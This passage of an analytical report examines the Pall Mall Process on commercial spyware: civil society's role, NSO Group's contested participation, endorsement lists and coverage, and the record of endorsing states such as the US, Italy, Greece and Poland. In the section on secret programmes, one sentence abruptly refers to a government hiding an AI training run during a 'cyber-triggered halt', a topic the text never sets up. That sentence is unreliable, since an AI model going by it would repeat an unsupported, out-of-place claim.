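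These accounts are compatible. Outsiders seem to have changed the text mainly where governments were indifferent or already agreed with them. An intelligence agency loses nothing when a government promises to protect penetration testers, but it could lose a great deal if it had to report the zero-days it buys or notify the people it hacks. The Code requires neither of these disclosures.

Ní Aoláin, who wrote *A Legal and Political Assessment of the Pall Mall Process*, is much more critical of the procedure. She told Panagiotopoulos that civil society's role is "ad hoc and unsystematic" and that the organisers always seem to bring in campaigners at the last minute. She said work on the Guidelines was moving very quickly without substantive engagement from human rights experts or civil society. Diplomats replied that there was "high international demand to act swiftly", which meant tight deadlines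 for everyone.

The reply is only partly convincing. A tight deadline is harder on a small campaign group than on a foreign ministry. Rice's account also suggests that the problem was the order of events, since civil society joined the general discussion early but had to wait for a text. The Guidelines took almost twelve months from the start of the consultation to adoption, compared with about eight for the Code, so urgency alone does not explain why campaigners would have come in late.

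The hosts have also admitted that participation is too narrow. Elizabeth Davies, who leads the British Foreign Office's policy work on the Process, spoke in June 2025 to a panel that included campaigners from Mexico, India, Pakistan and Lebanon. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #254 Spyware Accountability in Global South* (2025), she said that its efforts "haven't been inclusive enough so far" and that an initiative confined to the richer countries of the global North would never solve the problem.

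### Whether the Process makes spyware normal

Some of the people the hosts want to include reject the premise of the texts, and editing a list of good practices cannot settle that disagreement. On the same panel, Apar Gupta of India's Internet Freedom Foundation called for a moratorium on commercial spyware. Davies said the British government believes that the tools have legitimate uses in national security and law enforcement, with limits and safeguards.

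This disagreement underlies Ní Aoláin's charge that the Process normalises spyware. She argues in her paper that some uses may be inherently incompatible with European states' human rights obligations, and she sets "red lines" for the hosts' work on company rules, according to the University of Minnesota Law School. If she is right, oversight could not make those uses responsible, and campaigners who help improve the oversight clauses risk making something unlawful look respectable. David Kaye, a former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, warned the June 2025 panel that states are "driving trucks through any small space that they can carve out". He cited the European Union's Media Freedom Act, which he said leaves a little room for using spyware against journalism.

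Other critics have stayed in the Process. Krapiva told CyberScoop that civil society is sceptical of it because it is voluntary. But she also called it "really the only sort of multilateral effort that we have" and said it is at least a place to educate governments about the risks.

It is also hard to show that the Process has made governments more comfortable with spyware, because many had bought it before the Process existed. Some now discuss it openly, which is a clearer change. Openness helps a government that wants to present its hacking as ordinary police work. But critics can probably hold a government to account more easily if it has admitted to using spyware and published its rules than if it denies using it.

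### The dispute over spyware vendors

Campaigners also worry that companies might use the Process to improve their reputations. This was not much of a problem at first, because most of the companies taking part were not the ones causing concern. The Record named NCC Group, YesWeHack and Thales, none of which markets the kind of intrusion services that governments use against critics abroad. Katharina Sommer of NCC Group doubted that their participation was enough. In The Record's *Pall Mall Process to tackle commercial hacking proliferation raises more concerns*, she asked how the Process would reach "those whose behaviours and conduct needs to change".

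NSO Group took part anyway. Its spokesman, Gil Lanier, told CyberScoop in April 2025 that the company had attended virtual meetings and made recommendations, which the organisers had incorporated into "the report". He presumably meant the consultation summary, in which the organisers compiled suggestions from all sides without adopting them. If so, his statement is weak evidence that NSO influenced the Code.

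On 7 January 2026 NSO published a "transparency report" that presented its participation in the Pall Mall Process as a sign of responsible governance. Unlike earlier editions, the report gave no figures for customers the company had refused or dropped over abuses, according to The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking*. British and French officials said they had not invited NSO. A British official added that responding to a consultation does not mean the Process considers a company responsible. The hosts had already printed similar disclaimers in the 2024 consultation summary and the 2025 notice, but NSO still presented its participation this way.

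John Scott-Railton, the spyware researcher, called on the organisers to disqualify NSO. He pointed out that anyone can send a few emails to an open consultation and then present this as approval. Castillo Jiménez wanted to keep out companies with records like NSO's until they had shown a commitment to reform.

The Record found that many participants instead wanted vendors with a record of abuse to take part, in the hope that they would change. Some experts also feared that a clear line between responsible and irresponsible companies would drive the worst ones underground. One participant in the Paris conference thought that some governments, particularly the United States, would welcome such a line because it would help them decide where to apply countermeasures.

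By July 2026 the organisers had decided not to consult companies or people who are under sanctions, subject to restrictions for irresponsible conduct, or facing legal proceedings in participating states, diplomats told Panagiotopoulos. This appears to exclude NSO because of the American trade restrictions and a 2025 US court award of $168 million against it over the hacking of WhatsApp.

The rule makes it harder for a notorious company to advertise its participation, but a vendor that no participating state has restricted or taken to court can still take part, whatever its customers do with the product. In January 2025 The Record noted that none of the participating countries had followed the American sanctions and visa restrictions with similar steps. The rule also makes Sommer's problem worse, because the hosts will probably not consult the companies whose conduct most needs to change.

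### What governments gain, and what stays closed

Freedom House, an American democracy group, points out that governments rely on civil society and academic researchers to expose spyware abuse. Officials considering sanctions or export restrictions need to know who supplies whom, and researchers can tell them.

The Pall Mall drafters also heard objections while they could still change the wording. Security researchers had raised the same concerns about the Wassenaar controls, but by then members had already adopted them.

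Outside groups also bring publicity. On 30 October 2026 Apple sent spyware warnings to users in 99 countries. Krapiva used the occasion to tell the governments about to negotiate the Guidelines that they "must come to terms that the current system is not working", Starks reported.

But the outsiders have no authority over the intelligence services, and in many cases neither do the diplomats. Paulus writes that militaries have taken part only behind the scenes, if at all, and she wants the organisers to bring in the officials who develop hacking tools for governments. Shires told The Record that governments' differing definitions of "national security" prevent independent oversight of how they buy these tools.

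Attending the conference also doesn't give participants access to secret programmes, which even courts struggle to get. In India's Supreme Court case on Pegasus, an expert committee examined petitioners' phones. Gupta told the panel that Digital Watch transcribed that the petitioners still could not see the committee's findings in June 2025. Ana Gaitan, of the Mexican digital rights group R3D, said that victims in Mexico had filed criminal complaints in 2017, 2022 and 2023, and that the authorities claimed to have no records of whom they had targeted. A government that wanted to hide an AI training run during a cyber-triggered halt could similarly withhold information from outside experts, even if they had helped to write the agreement.

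## Which states endorsed, which stayed out, and why

Governments decided individually whether to endorse each of the three Pall Mall texts once it had been negotiated, so the lists of supporters differ. The Declaration lists 26 states, the Code has 27 endorsing states, and 14 governments endorsed the Guidelines at adoption. Eight states on the Declaration's list have never endorsed the Code, and nine that endorsed the Code are not on the Declaration's list.

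### The official lists

The Declaration's list was the easiest to join. The UK government published it under the heading "States and international organisations represented", and the text above it commits those listed to very little. Even so, some governments that attended the London conference are not on it.

The French Foreign Ministry's *Joint Communiqué of France and the United Kingdom on the Paris Conference* (2025) counted 21 governments supporting the Code on 4 April 2025 but did not name them. The update log for *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* shows that Romania and the United States joined next, followed by Finland and then South Korea, bringing the list to 25 names by 25 April. Latvia and Belgium were the last two, and the British government added Belgium on 23 October 2025. Removing the four April additions from the list of 25 leaves the original 21, which include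 Hungary, although some press reports have described it as absent.

Martin reports 14 endorsements of the Guidelines at a conference that 43 countries attended, but he names only six of the endorsing governments. The other eight are either marked "not named" in the table or missing from it, so a government marked "not named" may have endorsed the Guidelines.

| States and organisations | Declaration (2024) | Code (2025) | Guidelines (2026) |
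|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy, Japan, United Kingdom | Listed | Endorsed at adoption | Endorsed |
| United States | Listed | Endorsed by 25 April 2025 | Endorsed |
| Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Ireland, Poland, Slovenia, Sweden, Switzerland | Listed | Endorsed at adoption | Not named |
| Finland, Romania, South Korea | Listed | Endorsed by 25 April 2025 | Not named |
| Belgium | Listed | Endorsed by 23 October 2025 | Not named |
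| Austria, Ghana, Hungary, Kosovo, Luxembourg, Moldova, Netherlands, Slovakia | Not listed | Endorsed at adoption | Not named |
| Latvia | Not listed | Endorsed between 25 April and 23 October 2025 | Not named |
| Australia, Canada, Cyprus, Czechia, Malaysia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore | Listed | Not endorsed | Not named |
| African Union, Gulf Cooperation Council | Listed | Not endorsed | Not named |
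| Total | 26 states, 2 organisations | 27 states | 14 governments |

Most of the conflicting numbers come from different dates. CyberScoop's *Voluntary 'Pall Mall Process' seeks to curb spyware abuses* gave 21 signatories for the Code, which was correct on the day of adoption. Two other figures are harder to reconcile. A UK government news story says "over 27 countries" support the Code, but the official list has exactly 27. Martin also gives 27, then refers to "the remaining 15" that did not endorse the Guidelines, although subtracting the 14 that did leaves 13. His figure would be correct if two of the 14 had never endorsed the Code, but it may also be a mistake.

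### Who joined and who fell away

The United States was the most important latecomer because of its influence over the market. It was not among the first 21 endorsers of the Code, but it joined them within three weeks. It had joined the Declaration under President Biden, who had restricted federal use of spyware, and it endorsed the Code under President Trump. The new administration may have needed a few more weeks to clear the text, though that is a guess. In November 2026 the United States endorsed the Guidelines straight away. The State Department did not respond to Starks's request for comment.

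Luxembourg and Hungary, which endorsed the Code but were not on the Declaration's list, matter more to the spyware trade than their size suggests. Panagiotopoulos describes three kinds of country in the Pall Mall group: those with a lot of influence over the market, those that host vendors or parts of their corporate structures, and those where governments or others have seriously abused the tools. Luxembourg is in the second category and Hungary is in the third. Ireland and Italy (hosts) and Poland and Greece (abuse cases) were already on the Declaration's list and have also endorsed the Code.

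The list also became more European. Nineteen of the Code's 27 endorsing states belong to the European Union, and Britain, Switzerland, Moldova and Kosovo bring the European total to 23. The other four are Ghana, Japan, South Korea and the United States. The Declaration's supporters had included Malaysia and Singapore, and the two regional organisations had loosely connected it to Africa and the Gulf. The Code has no endorsing state in Southeast Asia, South Asia, Latin America or the Middle East, and Ghana is the only one in Africa.

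The African Union and the Gulf Cooperation Council did not commit their member states to anything by attending the conference, and the Declaration set out no actions for those states to take. Both organisations could have endorsed the Code, which is open to international organisations, but neither did.

Eight states are listed as supporters of the Declaration but not of the Code. The absence of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Norway is the hardest to explain, because all four supported the American-led joint statement of March 2023, which contained a firmer pledge on exports than anything in the Code. Costa Rica also supported that statement but has not endorsed the Code, so only six of the eleven governments behind the 2023 statement have endorsed the later text. The other five probably do not object to limits on spyware.

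Timing might partly explain why Australia and Canada did not endorse the Code. Both were in the middle of election campaigns when the Paris conference met, and by convention their governments avoid major new commitments during that period. But both elections were over within a month, and neither country had endorsed the Code by November 2026.

A general dislike of voluntary texts does not explain it either. In 2026 Spain hosted a summit on the responsible use of AI by armed forces (REAIM), and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* page lists 45 governments that endorsed the outcome document, including six of the eight: Australia, Canada, Cyprus, Czechia, Norway and Singapore. The comparison has limits, since a government can endorse a text on military AI without consulting its police and intelligence agencies about how they hack phones. But it shows that these six governments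 are willing to endorse international texts on sensitive security technology.

Some governments may also have stayed out because they took the Code seriously. A foreign ministry that means to keep its promises has to ask every agency that hacks whether it already follows the practices. One agency's objection can delay the answer for months, whereas a government that expects to change nothing can endorse the same day. This would help explain why Hungary endorsed the Code and Norway did not, but I know of no official account that confirms it, and the Code's qualifiers should have made endorsement fairly easy even for a cautious ministry.

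### Why fewer governments endorsed the Guidelines

Initial support has fallen with each text. In London, 25 of 34 states endorsed the Declaration, or about 74 per cent. In Paris, 21 governments endorsed the Code out of 45 states and international organisations at the conference, or 47 per cent. In November 2026, the share was 14 of 43, or 33 per cent.

Martin writes that it is not clear why so many held back. One plausible reason is that governments were still negotiating in the last two weeks before adoption, which left ministers little time to clear the final wording. If that was the main obstacle, more endorsements should follow, as they did for the Code, which gained four in its first three weeks.

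Some governments may also have been deterred because the Guidelines describe how companies should behave, and endorsing them invites questions about the companies a government licenses and buys from. Those questions would be awkward for a country with a spyware industry, but Italy has one and endorsed the Guidelines.

A less encouraging explanation is that interest is fading. No state has endorsed the Code since Belgium did so more than a year before the Guidelines, even though the hosts held events to recruit more. But at least 16 countries that had not endorsed the Code still attended the November conference. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center told Starks that the Process had good momentum but would need "to show some results soon" to keep it.

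### Israel and India

Israel and India both host many of the companies the Process is meant to influence, but Panagiotopoulos reports that neither government takes part. He calls this unsurprising to some extent but quotes no explanation from either government, so the reasons below are inferred from their circumstances.

Israel has a commercial reason to stay out, because the spyware companies NSO Group and Candiru are both Israeli. Its defence ministry already licenses spyware exports and has said that it approves sales only to governments and only for fighting crime and terrorism. This stated policy is close to the Code's practice of licensing a specific end-user for a lawful purpose, so endorsing the Code would not obviously force Israel to change its rules. The drawbacks would be political. Other endorsing states could cite the Code whenever an Israeli product was found on a journalist's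 phone, and Israel would have less freedom to use export licences as favours to friendly governments.

India's position is different because its best-known intrusion firms sell hacking as a service, often to private clients, and because the government is accused of using Pegasus. The Supreme Court case on those accusations was still open in June 2025. A government facing such accusations would find it awkward to publish a national position on responsible use or to promise independent review of its hacking. India also tends to be wary of rules written without it by a mostly Western group.

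### Spain, Cyprus and the United Arab Emirates

Paulus told Panagiotopoulos that Spain's absence was "striking". Spain belongs to the EU and NATO and works closely with both hosts, and its government has been both a target and a user of surveillance. In 2022 it disclosed a Pegasus infection on the prime minister's phone. Around the same time, the head of its intelligence service reportedly told legislators in a closed session that the service had spied on Catalan separatists with court approval. The government then dismissed her.

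That history could make ministers reluctant to reopen the subject, but this explanation is not very satisfying because Greece, Hungary and Poland all endorsed the Code despite spyware scandals at least as serious.

Cyprus is on the Declaration's list but not the Code's. Several surveillance companies have operated from the island, so it would lose some business under stricter export licensing. But the same is true of Italy, which is on the Code's list, and the Code leaves licensing decisions to national officials.

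Spain and Cyprus may also have stayed out for a reason unrelated to spyware. Neither recognises Kosovo as a state, and *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* lists Kosovo under the heading "Supporting States". Kosovo is absent from the Declaration's list, which includes Cyprus, and from the REAIM list, which includes both countries. This explanation is conjecture, and Greece, Romania and Slovakia endorsed the Code even though they don't recognise Kosovo either. However, Spain has usually been among the strictest of these five countries about sharing a list with Kosovo. If this is the obstacle, the hosts might remove it by changing a heading or adding a footnote.

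The United Arab Emirates is not named on the Declaration's or the Code's list, though it had an indirect presence in London as a member of the Gulf Cooperation Council. The country has been both a customer and a base for the trade. In 2021 three former members of the American intelligence services and military settled criminal charges over hacking work they had done for an Emirati company. The Code's practices on government hackers who move to the private sector address this kind of case, and the Emirates would have to limit its own recruitment to support them. That is a plausible motive for staying out, but the Emirati government has not given it as a reason.

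### China and Russia

China and Russia endorsed neither the Declaration nor the Code. The subject is still relevant to them, even if their agencies also build their own tools, because both countries have companies that trade in hacking tools or services. In February 2024, the month of the London conference, somebody leaked documents from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked foreign targets for government clients. In 2023 a Russian broker, Operation Zero, publicly offered up to $20 million for ways to break into iPhones and Android phones. Both businesses fall within the definition of a CCIC.

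Russia has argued for years that states should negotiate a binding treaty on information security at the UN. A non-binding text that two NATO members drafted is close to the opposite of what it wants. China has also generally preferred UN forums for cyber rules. These are long-standing positions on cyber diplomacy in general, and treating them as reasons for staying out of this Process is an inference.

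The hosts may not have tried very hard to include China or Russia. Britain had persuaded China to sign a declaration alongside the United States at its AI Safety Summit three months before the Lancaster House conference, so a joint text was possible. But that declaration did not ask governments to discuss their own espionage. Britain, France and the United States regularly accuse Chinese and Russian agencies of hacking them, which would have made it hard to agree on what counts as responsible intrusion.

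### Coverage measured three ways

How much of the problem the Code covers depends on what one counts.

| Measure | Endorsing states | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the United Nations | 26 of 193 | 13 per cent |
| Leading producer countries | 10 of 31 | 32 per cent |
| Main vendor clusters | 1 of 3 | 33 per cent |

The first row leaves out Kosovo, which is not a UN member. Counting all states understates the Code's reach, because many have never bought or sold a hacking tool. The British estimate of about 100 government buyers is a better denominator. Even if all 27 endorsing states were among those buyers, the Code would cover no more than about 27 per cent of government customers.

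The second row uses a figure attributed to a 2026 Ukrainian study, which reportedly puts 21 of 31 leading producer countries outside the Process. The figure is only a rough guide, because "outside" could mean two things. If it means that a country has not endorsed the Code, ten producers are inside. If the eight states that appear only under the Declaration also count as inside, and all eight are producers, the number rises to 18, or 58 per cent, without any government having promised anything more. The figure also depends on which countries are counted as producers, since Bromley and Maletta's 31 states include makers of interception equipment.

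DFRLab's researchers found that the spyware vendors and related firms they mapped cluster in Israel, India and Italy, the three countries in the third row. Only Italy has endorsed the Code. One in three is similar to the producer figure, but it gives each country equal weight, and Israel's companies have been far more prominent in the trade than a one-third share suggests. Vendors can also move to a country outside the Code, so it may not keep covering even the producers it covers today.

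Shires's distinction between misuse and proliferation helps in choosing among these measures. If the main concern is misuse, the measure to use is which buyers have endorsed, because the Code's practices on warrants, oversight and redress affect only the agencies of endorsing states. Most countries have not endorsed the Code, though several with documented abuses have. Producers are more relevant to limiting the spread of the tools, and Israel's absence alone probably matters more there than the endorsements of a dozen states with no spyware industry.

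None of the three measures accounts for where vendors' money comes from. Every member of the G7 group of rich democracies except Canada has endorsed both the Code and the Guidelines. A vendor that lost access to all six of those governments would lose some of its wealthiest potential customers, and American investors are an important source of finance for the industry. If endorsing states use their purchasing power, the Code could therefore have more influence over vendors in Israel than a list of countries suggests.

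### The case for a small group

The Declaration's participants resolved to start "an inclusive global process". In *Le processus de Pall Mall*, Rolland (2025), then deputy director for cybersecurity at the French foreign ministry, presented building an international consensus as the aim of French diplomacy on the subject. Paulus, by contrast, says the organisers deliberately chose a small group of like-minded states. Both descriptions can be right if the small group was meant as a first stage.

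There are good reasons to start without Israel, Russia and China. The market is growing, and governments took about eight months to get from the first questionnaire to the Code. If those three states had joined the negotiations, the text might have taken years and would probably have said even less about independent oversight. The group includes the United States, several countries that host vendors and several that have had spyware scandals. Its members can test and compare export licences or procurement rules, and other governments can copy whatever works.

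The number of states endorsing the Code grew from 21 to 27 in under seven months, and Belgium's decision shows that a state that holds back at first may endorse it later.

The Code's supporters are not especially like-minded. Five of the eleven governments that backed the stronger 2023 statement did not endorse the Code, while Hungary, whose government was accused of using Pegasus on journalists, did. Herpig and Paulus had recommended a coalition of liberal democracies in 2024, arguing that it could agree on more. The hosts ended up with a group that is too mixed for strict rules but still lacks Israel and India.

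This weakens the usual argument that leaving countries out lets the remaining members commit to more. The measures that would cost vendors the most business appear in the Code mostly as things to explore, and Israel could probably have accepted much of that wording. The hosts might answer that Israel would have weakened the text further or refused to come, which is hard to judge without a record of any invitation. But the text is not strong enough to show that its supporters gained much from the absence of the main countries where vendors are based.

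Exclusion also weakens the process's legitimacy. Some participants already suspected the hosts of protecting their own spyware companies. A list in which 23 of 27 states are European makes that suspicion more plausible, particularly to governments that have to buy such tools because they cannot build them.

The hosts are trying to widen the group. Diplomats told Panagiotopoulos that a commitment from every EU member state would send a strong signal. Eight have not yet endorsed the Code: Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Lithuania, Malta, Portugal and Spain. All but Lithuania endorsed the REAIM document, so they look like realistic candidates. Adding all eight would raise the Code's total to 35 and bring in two of the states with links to the trade, but Italy would still be the only vendor cluster in the group. The hosts have also held events in the Western Balkans, Southeast Asia and Latin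 America, and planned a workshop for Africa in autumn 2026. Panagiotopoulos mentions no event in the Middle East or South Asia, the regions that include Israel, the United Arab Emirates and India.

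## What endorsing states have done since

Nineteen months passed between the adoption of the Code in April 2025 and the third conference. The public record from that period contains very little evidence that endorsement changed what any government did. The best-known spyware cases in endorsing states mostly follow from events before April 2025, and on two important points American policy has become more permissive since the United States endorsed the Code.

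Convincing evidence of the Code's influence would be a new law, a refused export licence, a ban on buying from a vendor, a sanction or a prosecution. The action would have to date from after April 2025 and be linked to the Code, for example by a minister citing the text in parliament or a licensing office copying it into its guidance. Some doubt would remain even then, because a ministry can cite the Code when it announces a measure it had planned for years.

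Most licence refusals are not made public, unlike laws, sanctions and trials. Bromley and Maletta compiled the licences that EU members granted and refused for exports of surveillance tools, but their table ends in 2022. They want states to agree on minimum standards for publishing this data. Better data would still leave it unclear whether the Code caused the refusals, because the EU tightened its own export regulation in 2021, and that regulation binds 19 of the Code's 27 endorsing states. An Italian official who refuses a licence to export spyware, for example, is applying EU law that would bind Italy even if it had not endorsed the Code.

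An agency that quietly drops a vendor leaves no public trace, so governments may have complied more than outsiders can see. They may also have broken more promises, because much of what the public knows about abuses comes from civil society laboratories that examine victims' phones, and most victims never send a phone in.

### Why comparing members with outsiders proves little

Comparing the 27 endorsing states with all others would reveal little about the Code's effect. The endorsing states would probably look better, but they may have been better before they joined. *From Pegasus to Pall Mall*, by the security company Recorded Future, assesses that most countries using commercial hacking tools have limited oversight of them. Governments with strong oversight could endorse the Code easily because they already followed much of it.

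The two hosts, Britain and France, had arrangements matching some of the Code's firmest practices years before it was drafted. A 2016 British law requires a judicial commissioner to approve hacking warrants, and in 2018 the British signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, published its process for deciding whether to report a software flaw to the manufacturer or keep it secret. France has had an independent commission to examine intelligence surveillance requests since 2015. A survey taken today would count these arrangements as compliance, although they predate the Code. Since April 2025, the hosts' most visible work has been international. They have run workshops for other governments and negotiated the Guidelines. A British or French purchasing rule that cited the Code would be much better evidence that endorsement had changed something at home.

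Countries that took part in the Process without endorsing the Code would make a fairer comparison. Norway, Canada and Australia have institutions much like those of the endorsing states. If they adopted the same reforms at the same pace, endorsement probably made no difference. Checking this would require dated records from both groups, and the Process has no mechanism for collecting them, even from its own members.

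Paulus lists Ghana, Greece, Hungary, Italy and Poland as endorsing states whose governments had previously abused spyware. A change of conduct should be easier to see in these states than in Switzerland, because they had more room to improve.

### The United States

In September 2024 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a contract with the Israeli company Paragon, which makes the spyware Graphite. The Biden administration suspended the work within two weeks to check whether it complied with the 2023 executive order on spyware. ICE lifted the suspension on 30 August 2025, four months after the United States endorsed the Code.

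In July 2026, Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, demanded that ICE explain the purchase, according to CBS News' *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware* (2026). He also asked whether ICE had used the tool inside the United States. *Sen Peters Demands Answers on ICE's $2 Million Graphite Purchase* (Shaw, 2026) gives the price as $2 million.

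President Trump had not revoked the executive order when the work resumed. The purchase does not necessarily violate the order, which bars only spyware that officials judge too risky.

That conclusion needed explaining in this case. The order tells officials to consider whether foreign governments have used a product against journalists or activists, and by August 2025 Italy had a public scandal involving Graphite and those groups.

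Freedom House's *How the Pall Mall Process Can Help Combat Commercial Spyware Abuse* compares the US order to the Code's practice on excluding irresponsible vendors and calls it a roadmap for other governments. However, the order's effect depends heavily on the officials who apply it.

The United States has also lifted some of its spyware sanctions since endorsing the Code. In 2024 the Treasury sanctioned several people and companies linked to Intellexa, the group behind the Predator spyware, and the State Department began to restrict visas for people involved in spyware abuse. Freedom House called both steps exemplary, but both came before the Code. In December 2025, eight months after the American endorsement, the Treasury took three people linked to Intellexa off its sanctions list but kept the group's founder, Tal Dilian, on it. One of the three was Dilian's business partner, Sara Hamou.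 Officials described the removals as a routine response to petitions and said that the three had taken steps to separate themselves from the group.

A government that never lifts sanctions gives people no reason to leave a bad company, so the removals may have been justified. The timing was awkward, though, because the Treasury lifted its sanctions on Hamou while Greece was trying her, and a court in Athens convicted her two months later. As Paulus reads the Code, endorsing states such as the United States and Greece are supposed to coordinate sanctions and criminal charges.

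Neither decision clearly breaches the Code. An endorsing government commits only to exploring ways to exclude irresponsible vendors and to identifying possible penalties, and the United States had done both before it endorsed the Code.

Since April 2025, endorsing governments have punished some sellers of the kind the Code covers. In October 2025 a former executive of the American defence contractor L3Harris pleaded guilty to selling the company's exploits to a Russian broker, and in February 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero, the broker that had advertised payments in the millions for phone exploits. Britain sanctioned the Chinese hacking contractor i-Soon in December 2025. Both governments would very likely have taken these actions without the Code, since they had been penalising Russian and Chinese hackers for years. American prosecutors treated the L3Harris case as a theft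 of trade secrets, and British ministers presented the i-Soon sanctions as a response to Chinese hacking.

### Italy

The Italian scandal began in January 2025, when WhatsApp notified some 90 users that someone had targeted them with Graphite spyware. The targets included Francesco Cancellato, the editor of the news site Fanpage, and activists from a group that rescues migrants at sea. Freedom House cites reports that an Italian official admitted the intelligence services had authorised its use against some of them. Italy endorsed the Code in April, while the affair was still in the news.

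In June 2025 the Italian parliament's intelligence committee reported that the services had hacked the activists lawfully. It found no evidence that they had hacked Cancellato. A week later Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, published forensic evidence that someone had infected his colleague Ciro Pellegrino's phone with Graphite.

The Code recommends reviews like the committee's inquiry, but the committee had existed long before the Code and investigated because of a scandal. Its report also shows the limits of such a review, since it established that the services had permission to hack the activists, but the journalists still did not know who had hacked them.

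Paragon came closer to what the Guidelines later asked of companies when it suspended the Italian services' access to its tool in February 2025. The contracts ended later that year. Paragon said it ended them because the government refused its help in finding out whether someone had used the tool on a journalist. Italian officials disputed this account. Either way, Paragon stopped serving an endorsing state over suspected misuse more than a year before any government endorsed the Guidelines. It had a commercial reason to act, since it had advertised itself as the respectable alternative to NSO Group and was trying to sell to the United States.

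### Greece

Greece has produced the most important criminal verdict. In February 2026, after 39 hearings, an Athens court convicted Dilian, Hamou and two other people of offences that included violating the secrecy of communications, To Vima reported. The other two were Felix Bitzios, an Intellexa executive, and Yiannis Lavranos, whose Greek security firm bought Predator, according to ICIJ's *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal* (2026). More than 90 people were targeted in 2020 and 2021, according to local reports cited by The Record.

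The judge sentenced each defendant to more than 126 years in prison. Because the charges were misdemeanours, they would serve at most eight years, and the court suspended the sentences until the appeal. Human Rights Watch notes in *Greek court finds spyware executives guilty* (2026) that no Greek court had previously held spyware executives accountable for how customers used their technology.

The Code cannot have caused Greece's trial of people who sold and supplied spyware, though it describes just this kind of prosecution and the verdict came ten months after Greece endorsed it. The court had first planned to start the trial in March 2025, a month before governments adopted the Code, and then postponed it by six months, according to AFP's *Greece* (2025). The case grew out of disclosures in 2022 and the work of Greek journalists and investigators.

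The verdict also applied only to the commercial side. Amnesty International's *Greece* (2026) reports that in July 2024 the Supreme Court had cleared the intelligence services and political officials of wrongdoing. The government denies any political involvement. According to The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026), Dilian said in March 2026 that he would not be a scapegoat and that the technology had gone only to governments, which were responsible for how they used it.

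For a while, it seemed the trial might lead to a wider investigation. The Athens court sent its records to prosecutors so they could examine other people's possible involvement. In July, Zacharias Kesses, a lawyer for the victims, asked the Supreme Court prosecutor's office to reopen the Predator case, which it had shelved. *Predator Spyware Case Reopening Sought After Founder's Israeli Court Admission* (Carassava, 2026) reports that Kesses cited an Israeli court filing in which Dilian admitted selling the system to Greek authorities.

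On 17 November 2026, six days after the Guidelines conference, the same office shelved another complaint, in which an officer of the Greek intelligence service alleged espionage (Κοντοπούλου, *Υποκλοπές*, 2026). The prosecutor also explained why he would not open a new round of investigations (Μουστάκα, *Στο αρχείο και πάλι η υπόθεση των υποκλοπών*, 2026). The four defendants' appeal was still pending on 1 December (Dnews, *Σε απεργία «ποντάρει» το Μαξίμου για τη δίκη των υποκλοπών*, 2026).

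Eight hacking victims have sued Intellexa and 13 individuals for €1 million each, and a court will hear the case in April 2027. The Code commits endorsing states to supporting people who seek redress. These eight are relying on ordinary civil law, five years or more after the hacking, and The Straits Times lists no public body among the defendants.

### Poland and Hungary

Poland has investigated its former government's use of Pegasus more thoroughly than most countries have investigated similar cases. Parliament set up a committee of inquiry in January 2024, and that spring the justice minister reported that the authorities had targeted 578 people between 2017 and 2022. In November 2025 parliament lifted the immunity of Zbigniew Ziobro, a former justice minister. Prosecutors wanted to charge him with several offences, including misusing a fund for crime victims. Some of the fund's money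 had paid for Pegasus. Ziobro denies wrongdoing and calls the case political.

Poland endorsed the Code before those charges but after the inquiry began. It changed course because the opposition won the October 2023 election and several opposition politicians had been targets.

Hungarian prosecutors closed their investigation into Pegasus in June 2022 after finding no unlawful surveillance. In January 2026, Ziobro announced that Viktor Orbán's government had given him asylum. Poland wanted to put him on trial, partly over the purchase of spyware. Both countries had endorsed the Code on the day it was adopted, which calls for governments to work together on cross-border investigations. Orbán's government had political reasons unrelated to spyware for helping an ally, and a non-binding text was never likely to outweigh them.

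What happened in these cases had far more to do with elections, court calendars and journalists than with the Code. The Code may yet influence laws that ministries are still drafting, since nineteen months is a short time for legislation. But it is enough time for a state to issue guidance, change a purchasing rule or publish a national position.

### The Ukrainian study

In spring 2026, the Economic Security Council of Ukraine, a non-governmental organisation, presented the Ukrainian parliament with a study of the endorsing states as a group. According to a summary in Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026), the study contains little evidence that any endorsing state had changed how it handles intrusion tools. Spyware companies were still present, or had technical infrastructure for deploying the tools, in seven of them: the United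 States, France, Germany, Italy, Hungary, Greece and Ireland. The Tech Accord is a coalition of technology companies, including Microsoft and Cisco, whose products spyware vendors break into, so its members have an interest in stricter rules.

Mia Vybranovska's study looked at companies that develop, license or support technology for remote access to devices, data extraction and covert surveillance, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Israel, India, and Russia*. The count of large producers outside the Process comes from the same study. Studying companies can show where the industry is based, and could reveal that a vendor had closed an office or moved abroad. It would probably miss a licence that officials refused in private, or new instructions to police about when they may hack a phone.

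The presence of spyware vendors is also weak evidence of bad faith, because expelling them is not one of the Code's practices. A country could follow every practice and still have a vendor in its capital. A better measure would be whether vendors in those seven countries now face conditions they did not face in 2024.

The study's market figures don't show what 27 governments did either, because they come from a worldwide forecast. Vybranovska puts the market at more than $55 billion in 2025 and $168.7 billion by 2033, according to dev.ua's *Two-thirds of the largest producers of cyber-espionage tools are outside international control*. The 2025 figure is more than four times the often-repeated $12 billion, so the two probably cover different products.

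The main finding is still worth taking seriously because it agrees with the country records. It shows little visible change after a year, which doesn't prove that nothing changed. Its Ukrainian audience did not give up on the Process because of it. Pavlo Frolov, a member of parliament, told Komersant Ukrainian that he and his colleagues had started Ukraine's move to join.

### Apple's warnings

More recent evidence comes from Apple, which warned users in 99 countries on 30 October 2026. The company said it had warned people in more than 150 countries in total. Starks reported that its previous large batch of warnings had gone out in August.

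These numbers show that operators were still using commercial spyware across much of the world a year and a half after the Code. At least 72 of the 99 countries have not endorsed it, because only 27 have. But the 99 are the countries where the targets were, and Apple does not say who attacked them. An endorsing government may have targeted a reporter in a non-endorsing state, and the reverse is equally possible.

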